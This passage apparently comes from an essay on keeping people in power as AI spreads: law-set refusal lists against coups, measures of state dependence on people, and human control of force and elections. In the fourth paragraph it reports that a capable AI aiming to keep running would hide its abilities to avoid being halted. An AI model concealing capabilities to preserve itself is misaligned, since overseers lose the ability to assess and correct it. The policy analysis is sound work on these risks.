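The two dangers also call for different degrees of obedience. A system that always obeys its owner is useful to a plotter, while one that often refuses takes decisions away from people. A workable compromise might be a short list, set by law, of things systems must refuse to do. They could refuse to help anyone use force against parliament or cancel an election, but otherwise follow lawful instructions. Parliament would need to be able to change the list, and a plotter should not be able to change it alone.

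### Which remedies could work

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics. Mohseni would also track how much AI still depends on people for its labour, chips and electricity. To show how much it relies on people and on AI, a government could publish what share of its revenue comes from wages, how many people would have to cooperate to keep the police running for a month, and how long each ministry could work without its AI systems.

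Thezvi asks what anyone would do after measuring a problem. One answer is to set the response beforehand. For example, a tax office might have to run without AI for one week a year, and if it failed this test, it could automate nothing further until it passed. Some such rules would backfire. Mohseni shows that if people halt any AI system that looks too capable, a capable system that aims to keep running has a reason to hide what it can do. Ministries could also cheat, for instance by quietly bringing back retired staff for the test week.

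Reserving some decisions for people is hard because, as Thezvi expects, many may act as "sock puppets" who sign whatever an AI tells them to. But in some jobs a person's ability to refuse matters more than their accuracy. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, which matters more than whether a drone is a better shot. It makes sense to keep people in charge of using force against citizens, making arrests and certifying elections, even where machines would be faster. This makes a coup harder and keeps the state dependent on its citizens. It would do much less to keep people in control of the millions of routine benefit and tax decisions.

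Governments could also limit replacement by requiring ministries to employ a minimum number of people. This preserves people's influence only if the government depends on their work. If clerks only copy out decisions that software has already made, a strike would not disrupt the government. For workers to keep their influence, a government would have to leave some useful work to them and accept that it will cost more.

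Kulveit and colleagues also propose a progressive tax on AI revenue. This would make people better off without making anyone need them. Much like citizens of a Gulf monarchy, they would be comfortable for as long as the government chose to pay. Thezvi also doubts that tax offices could separate AI income from other income once people do most of their work under AI direction. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would make people somewhat less dependent on government budgets, as long as courts still protected their property.

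All these limits put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt them, so states would have to coordinate. Thezvi thinks this would be even harder than agreeing to pause the development of AI, because it would mean controlling how every company and government uses systems that already exist. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a general made a decision or merely approved a machine's. An international body strong enough to enforce the limits everywhere would also be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

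A narrower agreement would need less enforcement. States might agree to keep human crews in their police forces and the units that guard parliaments, since this would hardly weaken them against one another. Agreements on weapons for use against other states would be much harder to reach. Mohseni's model suggests trying early, because a party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, and people can insist on a binding commitment only while they can still halt the transition.
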